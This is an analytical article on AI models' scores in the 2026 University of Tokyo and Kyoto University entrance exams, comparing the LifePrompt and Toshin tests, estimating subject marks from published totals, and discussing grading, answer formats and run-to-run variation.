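The English paper also sets strict length limits. In most years, applicants summarize an English passage in 70 to 80 Japanese characters and write a composition of 60 to 80 English words. The questions state these limits, so a model can see them. ChatGPT's high mark in English offers some support for the idea that it lost marks in history because it couldn't see how long the lines were. The support isn't strong, because these tasks carry only part of the English marks, and summarizing one passage takes less planning than a long historical argument.

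Asia Business Daily names Japanese as another subject in which ChatGPT struggled, but it gives no mark. The model's other results allow an estimate for the science version of the paper, which carries 80 marks:

- ChatGPT lost 47 of the 550 points on the science track.
- It lost none in mathematics and about 12 in English.
- At 97%, it lost about three points in the scaled Common Test.
- It lost fewer than 12 points in physics and chemistry together.

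This leaves a loss of 20 to 32 marks in Japanese, or a score of 48 to 60 out of 80 (60% to 75%). The estimate assumes that LifePrompt counted physics and chemistry as the two science subjects. It could also be off by a few marks in either direction, because the 90% in English and the 97% in the Common Test are rounded, and a plain average of Common Test subjects may not match the university's weighting.

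A mark in that range is well below ChatGPT's full marks in mathematics but far above 25%. A model that could not write connected Japanese would be unlikely to reach it. Some of the lost marks may again be due to the form of the answers. Most answers in Tokyo's Japanese paper have to fit into a space on the answer sheet, and usually only the longest has a character limit.

Form can't fully explain ChatGPT's weak result in Japanese, though, because Japanese was also its weakest subject in the Common Test, which requires no writing. The model must have misread some passages or misjudged some of the choices there, and similar mistakes would have lost it marks at Tokyo however well it kept to the space available.

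Gemini's science total gives only a lower limit for its combined Japanese and English score. Gemini lost 54 points on that track, roughly nine of them through its average of 91.4 in the Common Test, which leaves about 45 for all the second-stage papers. Even if it lost all of those in Japanese and English, it would have scored about 155 of the 200 marks for the two subjects, or 78%. ChatGPT scored between 156 and 168 by the estimate above. So Gemini can't have done much worse than ChatGPT in the two languages, and it did better if it lost more than a few marks in mathematics, physics or chemistry. No published total allows the same calculation for Claude.

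### Training data as an explanation

According to Asia Business Daily, Nikkei attributed the uneven results to each AI having its own strengths, which depend on its training data and the characteristics of the model. This must be broadly right, because nearly everything a model does depends on how its developer built and trained it. But the same explanation would fit any set of marks, even if ChatGPT had scored 80% in world history and Gemini 25%.

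A more specific explanation would be that Google trained its model on more or better material about world history, and Anthropic did the same for Japanese history. The companies don't publish their training data in enough detail for outsiders to check this. The graders' comment on ChatGPT counts against it, because they found that the knowledge was there. If training made the difference, it was more likely training in how to write: how much to include, how closely to follow a length limit, and perhaps how a Japanese model answer is usually written.

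There is also very little evidence that the models have separate strengths. Three models each took two history papers, but the reports give figures for only three of the six marks and describe a fourth only as the highest of its group. Claude's world history mark is missing, so Claude may have been the best in both subjects. In that case, Claude wrote better history essays than the other two models, and there would be no separate strengths to explain.

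Before looking for causes, LifePrompt would need to show that the gap is stable. It could have each model answer the world history paper ten times, state the line length in the prompt, and ask two teachers to grade every answer without telling them which model wrote it. If ChatGPT's marks ranged from 15 to 45, the published 25% would mostly reflect one unlucky attempt. If they stayed near 15, ChatGPT would have a real weakness in this kind of essay. Repeating the test on several of Kawaijuku's unpublished mock exams would show whether the weakness extends beyond one year's questions. Old Tokyo papers would be less useful, because the models may have been trained on sample answers to them.

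Toshin gave the same OpenAI model more than 80% of the humanities marks in its own test of the 2026 Tokyo exam, but that total can't show whether the low history mark was a fluke. World history is worth 60 of the 440 second-stage marks, so a model that scored 25% on it and full marks on everything else would still get almost 90% overall.

LifePrompt could test the role of training data by breaking each essay topic into short factual questions and putting them to all three models. If ChatGPT answered as many correctly as Gemini, a lack of historical material in its training could not explain the gap between their essays. Finding the actual cause would probably require OpenAI or Google to train two versions of the same model, one with a particular body of material and one without it, and compare their essays.

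## Total scores, passing lines and the gaps between the models

ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than the best admitted applicant in all four comparisons for which the press reports give totals. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than the best applicant to Natural Sciences III. Claude Opus 4.5 passed on every Tokyo track and at Kyoto's Faculty of Medicine, but the reports don't give its total scores.

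The table compares the models' totals with the lowest and highest totals of the applicants admitted in 2026. An empty cell means the reports give no result.

| Track or faculty | Maximum | Passing line | Top admitted score | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Humanities and Social Sciences I | 550 | 325.01 | | 452 | Probably above 452 | Passed |
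| Tokyo, Humanities and Social Sciences II | 550 | 330.47 | | 452 | Probably above 452 | Passed |
| Tokyo, Humanities and Social Sciences III | 550 | 316.32 | 434 | 452 | Probably above 452 | Passed |
| Tokyo, Natural Sciences I | 550 | 303.39 | | 503 | 496 | Passed |
| Tokyo, Natural Sciences II | 550 | 305.00 | | 503 | 496 | Passed |
| Tokyo, Natural Sciences III | 550 | 346.09 | 453.60 | 503 | 496 | Passed |
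| Kyoto, Law | 885 | 558.08 | 734.91 | 771 | | |
| Kyoto, Medicine | 1,275 | 876.62 | 1,098.25 | 1,176 | | Passed |

ChatGPT's totals come from Kyodo News and Gemini's 496 from Asia Business Daily. Kyoto University published the Kyoto passing lines and top scores. The Tokyo passing lines come from AcademicJobs' *University of Tokyo Announces 2,990 Qualified Applicants*, and the top Tokyo score of 453.60 comes from AcademicJobs' *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement*. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and a weak source, and the second article misreports at least one change from 2025. But the passing lines it gives for Tokyo are between 55% and 63% of the maximum, close to the 60% or so that Toshin describes as usual, and the top score agrees with Kyodo's 453.

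ChatGPT's lead in Natural Sciences III was 49.4 points, which headlines gave as 50 because Kyodo dropped the decimals from the human scores. Its lead in Kyoto Medicine was about 78 points, but the maximum score there was much higher. As a share of the maximum, ChatGPT's lead over the best applicant was 9% in Tokyo science, 6% in Kyoto Medicine, 4% in Kyoto Law and 3% in Tokyo humanities. Slightly generous grading could therefore also have produced the lead in Kyoto Law, as it could in Tokyo humanities.

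Asia Business Daily also reports that ChatGPT beat the top applicant's score on every other track and in every other faculty at both universities, but it doesn't give the totals. ChatGPT's lead may have been smaller in Kyoto's Faculty of Letters than in Law, because the best Letters applicant scored 638.46 of 750 points, or 85%, compared with 83% for the best Law applicant.

### Passing and beating the best applicant

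In Natural Sciences III, the top admitted score is 107 points above the passing line, but some coverage treats a pass as a win over every applicant. Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026) states that all three models beat every human applicant, but gives totals only for ChatGPT. Asia Business Daily's more detailed and careful account reports that OpenAI's and Google's models beat the best human in Natural Sciences III. For Claude, it reports only that the model exceeded the passing lines.

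Claude's science total was therefore probably between 347 and 453. Nikkei and a summary of its article both single out two models, which they would hardly have done if all three had beaten the best applicant. Nikkei also wrote that all the models performed at the level of Tokyo's top candidates, which may be the source of Gizchina's claim. A total of 440 would fit that description and still be below the best applicant's.

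A model can pass overall and still do poorly on some papers. If Claude scored 90% on the Common Test, which scales to 99 points, it needed about 247 of the 440 second-stage marks to pass in Natural Sciences III. If LifePrompt counted the physics paper, Claude's full marks there gave it 60 of those, so it could have passed with just under half the marks on the other papers.

Claude's pass at Kyoto is the more impressive of the two, because the passing line there was 69% of the maximum, compared with 63% for Tokyo's Natural Sciences III. This assumes that LifePrompt meant the department that trains doctors. Kyoto's Faculty of Medicine also has a department of human health sciences, which is scored out of 1,025 and had a passing line of only 518.50. ChatGPT's 1,176 exceeds that maximum, and LifePrompt presumably used the same department for all three models.

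Gemini clearly beat the best applicant in Tokyo science, and Asia Business Daily reports "top-level results" for it on all Tokyo tracks. The article reports such results at Kyoto for ChatGPT but not for Gemini. Gemini may have fallen short of the top score in some Kyoto faculties, or the summary may have left out its Kyoto results.

The human scores also vary from year to year. According to the University of Tokyo, the best applicant to Natural Sciences III scored 464.19 in 2024 and 473.06 in 2025, so 2026's top score of 453.60 was the lowest of the three. All six passing lines also fell from 2025 to 2026, with the largest drop, 23 points, in Natural Sciences III. ChatGPT's 503 would have been 30 points above the best applicant's score in 2025, and Gemini's 496 would have been 23 points above it.

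That comparison across years is rough, because the models didn't take the 2025 exam. Still, a hard exam probably increases the lead of a model that already gets full marks in some subjects. Toshin considered the science mathematics paper harder in 2026, and ChatGPT got all 120 marks on it. An easier paper would have raised the applicants' marks but not ChatGPT's, so part of the 50-point lead may come from how hard the 2026 exam was.

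### Gemini's humanities total

Asia Business Daily reports that Gemini's "total score in humanities subjects" on the Tokyo exam was higher than ChatGPT's. The English phrase could mean the total out of 550 on the humanities tracks, or only the marks in subjects such as Japanese and history.

The whole total is more likely. Japanese uses one word, *bunkei*, for both humanities subjects and the humanities side of an entrance exam. Kyoto University's results table, for example, uses it to separate applicants who sat the humanities version of a faculty's exam from those who sat the science version. A translator could easily have written "humanities subjects" where Nikkei meant the humanities tracks. The same English text mistranslates the physics paper as a "Department of Physics".

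If this reading is right, Gemini scored more than 452, which also puts it above the best applicant to Humanities and Social Sciences III, who scored 434. It would also mean that ChatGPT won in science by seven points and Gemini won in humanities by an unknown margin.

If the phrase covers only the humanities subjects, ChatGPT could still have had the higher total. It was about six points ahead after the Common Test, and it may have gained a few more in mathematics, where it got full marks. To overtake it, Gemini would have needed to outscore it by more than that combined lead in Japanese, English and its two history or geography papers. Gemini led by 33 marks in world history alone, so it could well have done this if LifePrompt counted world history for both models.

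### Where the seven points in science came from

Most of ChatGPT's lead over Gemini in science probably came from the Common Test in January and very little from Tokyo's own exam.

LifePrompt and Nikkei tested the models on 15 of the Common Test's 21 subjects. ChatGPT averaged 96.9 out of 100 and Gemini 91.4, compared with an estimated 58.1 for human test-takers in those subjects, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*, which relays a report by the news agency Xinhua. ChatGPT got full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* adds that LifePrompt blocked access to search engines.

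Tokyo scales the Common Test to 110 points, so each percentage point on the test adds 1.1 points to the total score.

1. ChatGPT's 96.9% becomes 106.6 points, and Gemini's 91.4% becomes 100.5. The difference is about six points.
2. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 503 − 106.6 = 396.4 for ChatGPT and 496 − 100.5 = 395.5 for Gemini.
3. On the second-stage exam, both models therefore won about 90% of the 440 marks, and ChatGPT's lead was about one mark.

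A grader might deduct more than one mark for a missing line in a proof. The published totals are also whole numbers, so the missing decimals alone could change the gap by almost a mark either way.

The calculation assumes that LifePrompt reused the January marks and that the "Gemini 3.0 Pro" of January was the Gemini 3 Pro Preview of the later test. Both assumptions seem safe. The calculation also assumes that an average over 15 subjects is close to the mark for the subjects that count in Natural Sciences III, which is less certain. Applicants there take fewer subjects, and the 1,000 marks are divided unequally among them. Japanese, English and mathematics carry 200 each, two sciences carry 200 together, and one social studies subject and informatics carry 100 each.

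ChatGPT's published subject marks allow a rough check. It lost about 20 of the 1,000 marks in Japanese, its worst subject at 90%, and none in mathematics, chemistry or informatics. Kyodo also reports that it scored 97% on the subjects that applicants to Humanities and Social Sciences I usually take. That is a loss of about 30 marks, only about ten of them in English and the other subjects outside Japanese. If its physics mark was perfect or nearly so, ChatGPT had about 970 to 980 marks on the Natural Sciences III subjects, or 106.7 to 107.8 points after scaling. The average of 96.9 gave 106.6, so using the right subjects would change very little for ChatGPT, and any change would shrink its second-stage lead further.

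This check is not possible for Gemini because the reports give only its average. The next table shows how the result would change with Gemini's mark on the Natural Sciences III subjects, with ChatGPT's second-stage score held at 396.4.

| Gemini's Common Test mark | Scaled to 110 | Gemini's second-stage mark | Leader on the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 104.5 | 391.5 | ChatGPT, by about 5 |
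| 93% | 102.3 | 393.7 | ChatGPT, by about 3 |
| 91.4% | 100.5 | 395.5 | ChatGPT, by about 1 |
| 90.5% | 99.6 | 396.4 | Level |
| 88% | 96.8 | 399.2 | Gemini, by about 3 |

Gemini's true mark could be above or below its average. According to Bursa, the models were strongest in mathematics and the sciences, which make up 40% of the marks for Natural Sciences III, and weaker in Japanese and geography. Applicants to this track can avoid geography but must take Japanese, which counts for a fifth of the Common Test marks, far more than in a plain average of 15 subjects. Gemini would score higher on this track's subjects than its average suggests if most of the marks it lost were in geography and history, and lower if they were in Japanese.

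The marks in the table are all close together, though. Even if Gemini had 95%, ChatGPT's second-stage lead would be five marks out of 440. The scores of 503 and 496 are some evidence that ChatGPT was better at a multiple-choice test, but very little evidence that it was better at Tokyo's written science exam.

The same calculation puts Gemini ahead in the humanities. ChatGPT's 97% in the Common Test implies that it scored about 345 of the 440 second-stage marks, or 78%. If Gemini's total was at least 453 and its Common Test mark was again close to its average, it scored at least 352 in the second stage. Gemini would then have beaten ChatGPT by at least seven marks on the humanities papers, while the two were almost level on the science papers. On the University of Tokyo's own exam alone, Gemini has a slightly better record than ChatGPT.

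### Which two history or geography papers counted

ChatGPT's humanities total depends heavily on whether LifePrompt counted the model's 15 marks in world history. The reports don't name the two papers that counted, but ChatGPT's other marks give some indication of which they were.

ChatGPT lost 98 of the 550 points on the humanities tracks. It lost none in mathematics, about 12 in English and about three on the Common Test. The remaining 83 or so must have come from Japanese, worth 120 points, and the two history or geography papers, worth 60 each.

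If world history was one of the two social studies papers, it accounts for 45 of the 83 lost marks and leaves 38. ChatGPT's science total implied a score of 60% to 75% in Japanese. At 60% on the humanities version, it would have lost 48 marks, more than the 38 left. At 75% it would have lost 30, so it could have lost only eight on the other social studies paper, a score of 87%. That seems unlikely in either Japanese history, where ChatGPT reportedly struggled, or geography, where the models lost marks in January because they had trouble with world maps.

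The numbers fit better if LifePrompt left world history out. ChatGPT would then have lost between 35 and 53 of the 120 marks for Japanese history and geography, averaging 56% to 71%. That would be weak by its own standards, as the reports describe. LifePrompt may instead have counted world history, with the 25% applying only to the essays, as in Kyodo's version. ChatGPT would then have scored more than 15 marks on the world history paper.

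This is weak evidence, because it relies on an estimate from the science version of the Japanese paper, which has different questions. But the choice of papers could change the headline result. If the 452 includes 38 marks each for Japanese history and geography, in the middle of the range above, replacing either with world history would lower the total by 23 marks to 429. ChatGPT would still have passed easily on all three humanities tracks, but it would not have beaten the best applicant's 434.

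If the 452 already includes the 15 marks from world history, replacing that paper with one on which ChatGPT scored 38 would raise its total to 475 and its lead over the best applicant from 18 points to 41.

Gemini's total depends less on the choice of paper, at least between the two with published marks. It scored 48 in world history and 42 in Japanese history, so swapping one for the other changes its total by six. Its geography mark is unknown. If LifePrompt left world history out for both models, the 33-mark gap on that paper can't explain Gemini's higher humanities total, and the difference would have to come from Japanese, English or the other papers that counted.

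A fair rule would fix the two subjects before grading. A human applicant spends years preparing for two of these subjects and cannot take all three and keep the best two marks. LifePrompt could have unintentionally given the models that advantage by testing every subject and then adding up a total. On the science tracks, the choice matters less for ChatGPT, which scored above 90% in both physics and chemistry.

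### What the comparison with applicants measures

Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio University professor who compared AI's marks to a calculator's speed at sums, objects to the contest itself because AI is good at taking in huge quantities of existing data. He told Kyodo that humans remain better at creating new value.

He is right that the contest is uneven. Applicants write by hand and have a fixed time for each paper, while the reports don't give the models' times. An entrance exam can't settle his claim about new value, because the examiners already know the answer to every question. The claim looks doubtful, at least in mathematics, given the best model's results on the research problems of First Proof.

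The human scores help put a score such as 496 out of 550 in context for readers who don't know the exam. Scores among those admitted to Natural Sciences III ranged from 346 to 453.60, a spread of just over 107 points. ChatGPT's lead over the best applicant is almost half of that spread, and its lead over Gemini is about a fifteenth.

On the Common Test, however, the highest mark among applicants who passed Tokyo's first screening in 2025 was 990 out of 1,000, and the highest in Natural Sciences III was 989. Both are above ChatGPT's 97% in 2026. The two years' questions differ, but the comparison makes Gizchina's claim that AI outperforms all 500,000 or so test-takers on structured subjects hard to believe for the Common Test as a whole. An applicant could also tie with ChatGPT in subjects where it got full marks. Gemini's average of 91.4 is closer to the level of a serious applicant. According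 to IntelliNews, Kawaijuku estimated that 89% gave an applicant an even chance of admission to Humanities and Social Sciences I.

ChatGPT's lead over the best human must therefore come almost entirely from the second-stage written exam. Even if the best applicant to Natural Sciences III scored only 90% on the Common Test, that person would have earned about 355 points in the second stage, compared with roughly 396 for each of the two models.

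Satoshi Endo, LifePrompt's founder, told Kyodo that companies will need to adopt AI while considering how their operations will look in 10 to 20 years. The exam results support his point about speed, since OpenAI's models failed in 2024 and beat the best applicant in 2026. The results are much less useful as a guide to what companies should do, because an exam question is complete and has a marking scheme, while much of the work in a company is figuring out which problem to solve.

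Gizchina attributes to Endo the more cautious remark that AI still can't adequately process Japanese-language information for essay writing. The remark fits ChatGPT, whose weak subjects on the Tokyo exam were Japanese and history. But it is hard to reconcile a general claim about AI with Endo's own test, in which Gemini scored 80% in world history with answers written in Japanese.

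## A second test of the Tokyo exam that ranked the models differently

Two months before LifePrompt's marks came out, Toshin gave the same University of Tokyo papers to three AI models and got a different winner. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, Gemini 3.1 Pro second and GPT-5.2 third, in both humanities and science. Toshin's parent company, Nagase, said in a release on 3 March 2026 that all three won at least 80% of the marks in each, and that Claude came close to 90%.

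These rates cover only the second-stage exam. Eighty percent of its 440 marks is 352, more than the 2026 passing score of 346.09 for Natural Sciences III, a score that includes the Common Test. Even the weakest of the three models would have passed on that track with a zero in the Common Test. Toshin based its claim of a comfortable pass on the usual passing line of about 60%.

The release gives no exact totals, and the only subject score it reports is the perfect mark that all three models got in humanities mathematics. Claude scored below 90% overall and GPT-5.2 scored at least 80%, so the totals were fairly close, with fewer than 44 marks between first place and third.

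### Figures, regions and historical sources

Toshin found that the models had trouble both reading information from figures and drawing figures. On a question that asked them to draw a region in the plane, Claude worked out the formulas needed but could not draw the region.

An invented example shows what such a question demands. Suppose applicants must draw all points (a, b) for which x² + ax + b = 0 has two real solutions, possibly equal, that both lie strictly between 0 and 1. The algebra gives four conditions:

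- a² ≥ 4b, so that the solutions are real
- −2 < a < 0, so that their midpoint lies between 0 and 1
- b > 0, so that the curve is above the axis at x = 0
- 1 + a + b > 0, so that it is above the axis at x = 1

The region is a thin curved triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 1). An applicant has to sketch it, shade it, and state that it includes the curved edge but not the two straight edges. A model that stops after the four conditions has done most of the mathematics but has not answered the question. A grader might withhold four or five of the 20 marks for the missing drawing.

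In Japanese history, the models tended to summarize the sources, but applicants have to restate them in the historical terms that the examiners want. Toshin suggested that the concrete details of the passages may have distracted the models from doing this. For example, a passage might describe villagers who abandoned their fields together until the landowner lowered the rent (again an invented case). "The villagers left because the rent was too high" would only summarize the passage. A good answer would say that a self-governing village of the Muromachi period used collective flight, for which Japanese historians have a specific word, to bargain with the owner of an estate.

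This fits LifePrompt's results, where Gemini scored ten percentage points lower on the Japanese history paper than on the world history paper, which has no such passages to paraphrase.

The models finished each history paper in one or two minutes and mathematics in under 20, whereas human applicants get 150 minutes for the science mathematics paper. The speed may have contributed to the weak history answers, since a minute or two leaves little time to plan several essays, but Toshin didn't test whether more time would have helped.

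### What differed between the tests

The table compares the two procedures, with LifePrompt's model versions as Asia Business Daily reports them.

| | LifePrompt | Toshin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Google's model | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| OpenAI's model | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2, mode not stated |
| Question text | Images of the pages | Typed text |
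| Figures and tables | Images of the pages | Separate images |
| Limits given in lines | Not stated | Converted at 30 characters a line |
| Graders | Kawaijuku teachers | Toshin's teaching staff |
| Answer key | Not described | Toshin's own, written on the exam day |
| Timing | Not stated; results in April | Exam days, straight after the papers ended |
| Marks counted | Second stage and Common Test | Second stage only |
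| Runs per model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Order in science | ChatGPT, Gemini, then probably Claude | Claude, Gemini, GPT |
| Order in humanities | Gemini probably ahead of ChatGPT; Claude's place unknown | Claude, Gemini, GPT |

The two rankings differ less than the headlines suggest. In humanities, Gemini beat OpenAI's model in Toshin's test and probably in LifePrompt's too. In science, ChatGPT beat Gemini by seven points in LifePrompt's test, but about six of those came from the Common Test, which Toshin left out, so a swing of a few marks on the written papers was enough to reverse the order. Claude's rise to first place still needs explaining.

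### OpenAI's model in both tests

GPT-5.2 is the only model in both tests, so its marks are the best available check on the conditions. In LifePrompt's test, it scored an estimated 396 of the 440 second-stage marks in science (90%) and about 345 in humanities (78%). In Toshin's test, it scored below Claude's near-90% in science and at least 80% in humanities. Its science mark therefore fell by up to 44 marks, and its humanities mark rose by at least seven.

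Graders who were stricter or more generous overall would have moved both marks in the same direction, so something must have affected the two sides of the exam differently.

In the humanities, the different rankings may well come from how the two tests handled answer length. Where a question gave no character limit, Toshin calculated one from the number of lines on the answer sheet and put it in the prompt. LifePrompt's graders took marks off overlong answers, and ChatGPT scored only 25% in world history. If LifePrompt left out the line length, Toshin corrected a problem that could have caused those deductions. Toshin's published comments criticize the content of the history answers but don't mention their length. The evidence is circumstantial, because Toshin gives no world history mark.

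The fall in science could simply be due to a different model setting. OpenAI offered GPT-5.2 in a fast mode as well as the Thinking mode that LifePrompt used, and Toshin's release names only "GPT (5.2)", without specifying the mode. Such settings can greatly affect scores. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 series on South Korea's university entrance exam and found that increasing the reasoning effort raised the score from 82.6 to 100 but used four to five times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes).

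Full marks in humanities mathematics are some evidence that Toshin didn't use the fast mode. The answering time for mathematics would also be evidence if GPT-5.2 was among the slower models, but Toshin doesn't break the times down by model. Because the mode is unknown, OpenAI's third place could be the result of the setting Toshin chose.

### Newer versions of Claude and Gemini

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished first in science in LifePrompt's test, where it was the newest of the three models. It finished last in science in Toshin's test, where it was the oldest. Toshin gave age as a reason for leaving out DeepSeek, whose latest model dated from the same month as GPT-5.2.

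The newer version of Claude probably explains much of the difference in its results. Opus 4.5 apparently did not beat the top applicant's 453.60 in LifePrompt's test. If it scored about 90% on the Common Test, which would give it 99 points, it got at most about 354 second-stage marks in science, or 80%. Opus 4.6 scored close to 90% in Toshin's test. If it got 88% in science, it scored 387 marks, at least 33 more than Opus 4.5. With that score, Opus 4.6 would have needed only 61% on the Common Test to beat the top applicant as well.

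Gemini 3 Pro Preview won an estimated 395 or so marks in science in LifePrompt's test. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished behind a Claude model that scored below 396, so it won no more marks than the old version and probably fewer. Perhaps Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better at this exam. But GPT-5.2, which was unchanged apart from its mode, also scored lower in science, which suggests that something about Toshin's procedure made science marks harder to get. If so, the procedure could have hidden an improvement in Gemini, and Claude improved by more than 33 marks.

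All of this depends on an inference about Opus 4.5, whose total is missing from the press reports, and on the assumption that LifePrompt ran that model with extended reasoning. If it didn't, the difference between the two Claudes is partly a difference in settings, and the case for the newer version is much weaker. Toshin's staff could easily settle the matter by giving Opus 4.5 their typed papers and grading its answers with the same key.

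### Typed text instead of page images

Typing out the questions should help the models. Pyeon and colleagues tested 24 models on all 46 mathematics questions of the exam held in November 2025. Seven researchers transcribed the questions by hand within two hours of the exam's release. The models received each question as text only, as an image only, or as text with the figure attached, with prompts in Korean and English. They consistently did better with text than with images.

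Toshin's marks should therefore have been higher than LifePrompt's for the same model, but in science they were lower for GPT-5.2. Typed text can't explain that fall, though it could explain some of the rise in humanities, because the Japanese paper has long passages of vertical text where a model reading page images can misread a character or lose its place.

The format could have changed the order of the models only by helping one more than another, which is possible. If Claude was worse than ChatGPT at reading a scanned page, it lost marks under LifePrompt's procedure that it did not lose under Toshin's. The Korean study makes the general effect believable, but it used only mathematics questions with five answer choices or a whole number to fill in, which are very different from reading classical Chinese off a scan.

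### Two sets of graders

Tokyo doesn't publish how it divides the marks within each paper, so Toshin's staff had to devise their own scheme. The same answers can get different marks under two reasonable schemes.

A hypothetical model that earns 40% on the long world history essay and 90% on the rest of the 60-mark paper would score 8 + 36 = 44 if the essay is worth 20 marks, but 12 + 27 = 39 if it is worth 30. The change in weighting alone lowers its score by five marks, and it would raise the score of a model with the opposite strengths.

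The question about drawing a region is the most concrete sign of a difference. In Toshin's test, Claude got no further than the formulas. The question very probably came from the science mathematics paper, because Toshin mentions it in a passage on mathematics and all three models got full marks on the humanities paper. Kawaijuku's teachers graded the same science paper and gave ChatGPT 120 out of 120. So either ChatGPT produced an acceptable drawing in LifePrompt's test, perhaps by writing code, or the teachers accepted a description in words. If Toshin deducted marks for the missing figure and Kawaijuku didn't, that difference in grading outweighs ChatGPT's one-mark lead over Gemini on LifePrompt's second-stage papers.

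Neither group of graders had an obvious favorite. Toshin sells AI-based practice courses and a system that helps teachers correct essays, so it has a reason to like good AI results in general, but it says it doesn't want to tie itself to one model.

### Chance between runs

LifePrompt and Toshin could have got different rankings even if they had used the same model versions, prompt and graders, because a model doesn't write the same answer every time.

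How much this matters varies by model. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the problems from eight programming contests and converted the results into the ratings that human contestants get. MiniMax-M2's rating went from 1832 to 1503 to 1483, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919 and 1948. A single run would have been a decent guide to Kimi K2's ability but not to MiniMax-M2's.

*User-Grounded Fidelity Probes*, a 2026 preprint by Higashida from the University of Osaka, gives the clearest reason for caution in comparing Claude models. Higashida asked models to write a program that adds numbers the way a person does on a Japanese abacus, then ran each program on the sequence 4, 1, 9, 8, 5, 7, 6 and counted how many steps it got through, from 0 to 7.

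The steps get harder early on. Each column of the abacus has four beads worth one each and one bead worth five. Setting 4 is simple, but to add 1, the program must clear the four small beads and bring in the five. To add 9 to that 5, it must take away 1 and carry 10 to the next column, which makes 14. The running total then goes to 22, 27, 34 and 40, so an error in carrying makes every later total wrong. The task suits this purpose because people rarely write down the bead positions along the way, so a model can't easily recall the answer from memory.

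In single trials, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 2, and the larger Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 7. Higashida at first treated the gap as a clear difference in ability, then repeated the task five times with each model.

| Model | Five scores out of 7 | Times it reached 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7, 7, 3, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 |
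| GPT-5 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 |

The difference between the three Claude models disappeared, because each had failed one trial in five. Haiku had happened to fail in the trial that Higashida saw first. If each model's true success rate is four in five, a single trial of each will show a false difference nearly half the time.

Higashida concludes that only GPT-5 reaches the top score reliably. Five runs are too few to establish this, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed in all five about one time in three. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model, looked reliable after three runs, scoring 7 each time, but it scored 3 in one of the two runs Higashida added. The preprint also covers only one programming task, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are equally good at Tokyo's exam.

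A score on a whole exam varies less than a score on one task, because good and bad luck on different questions partly cancel out. But a model can lose more marks on one failed proof in Tokyo's science mathematics paper than the difference between two models' totals. Suppose one model is seven marks better than another on average, and each model's second-stage total has a standard deviation of ten marks (an invented figure) from run to run. With one run each, the worse model would score higher about 30% of the time. Averaging ten runs each would cut that to about 6%.

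*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this on real models, with 30 runs of each setup. On questions that require facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on average than Claude Haiku 4.5 but outscored it in only 88% of paired runs. In the other 12%, comparing a single run of each would have hidden or reversed that order. A companion test of ways to prompt one model found that choosing the most likely output at each step did not remove the variation between runs.

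The same study also found that the tendency of a whole run to go better or worse accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in its comparison of models. The choice of task, the difficulty of the questions and the fit between particular models and particular questions mattered far more, although about a quarter of the variation remained unexplained. This makes causes such as the prompt, the version and the division of marks a more likely explanation than a lucky run for Claude.

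Toshin's own results weakly support the same conclusion. If the three models were equally good and the science and humanities exams were independent, the models would rank in the same order on both only one time in six. But the exams aren't independent, because both include the same English paper, worth 120 marks, and a model that does well on it gains in both.

Publishing the marks for each question would help even without more runs, and Toshin and Kawaijuku must both have them. *MARO* (2026), a paper about AI systems that answer questions on Korean policy reports, follows earlier advice to analyze the differences between systems' scores on each question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. A lead for Claude spread over 30 questions would be much better evidence than the same lead from one proof.

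### A reporter's trial in South Korea

In Jung's November trial with South Korea's entrance exam, a newer Claude model, Opus 5.5, answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly, in less than five minutes by its own estimate. The free version of the AI search tool Perplexity got 71 of the 74 right, and the free version of ChatGPT got 60.

Jung warns that the trial was not a controlled ranking, and Opus 5.5 ran at a high effort level on a paid plan. The formulas in the exam file came through as garbled text, so Opus 5.5 turned the pages into images and read those. It also wrote code to check two probability questions. Perplexity left two questions blank because it couldn't recover a chart and a graph from the same kind of file. Images worked better than the garbled text here, so the Korean researchers' finding that text is better than images applies only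 when somebody has transcribed the text properly.

ChatGPT's 60 is also hard to interpret. It got all the English questions right, but in mathematics it got 32 of 46 right and two wrong, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. That is 94% of the 34 mathematics questions it answered. An exam counts a blank as a failure, so 32 out of 46 is a fair mark for that free product on that day, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's best model would have done with the same effort setting and tools as Claude.
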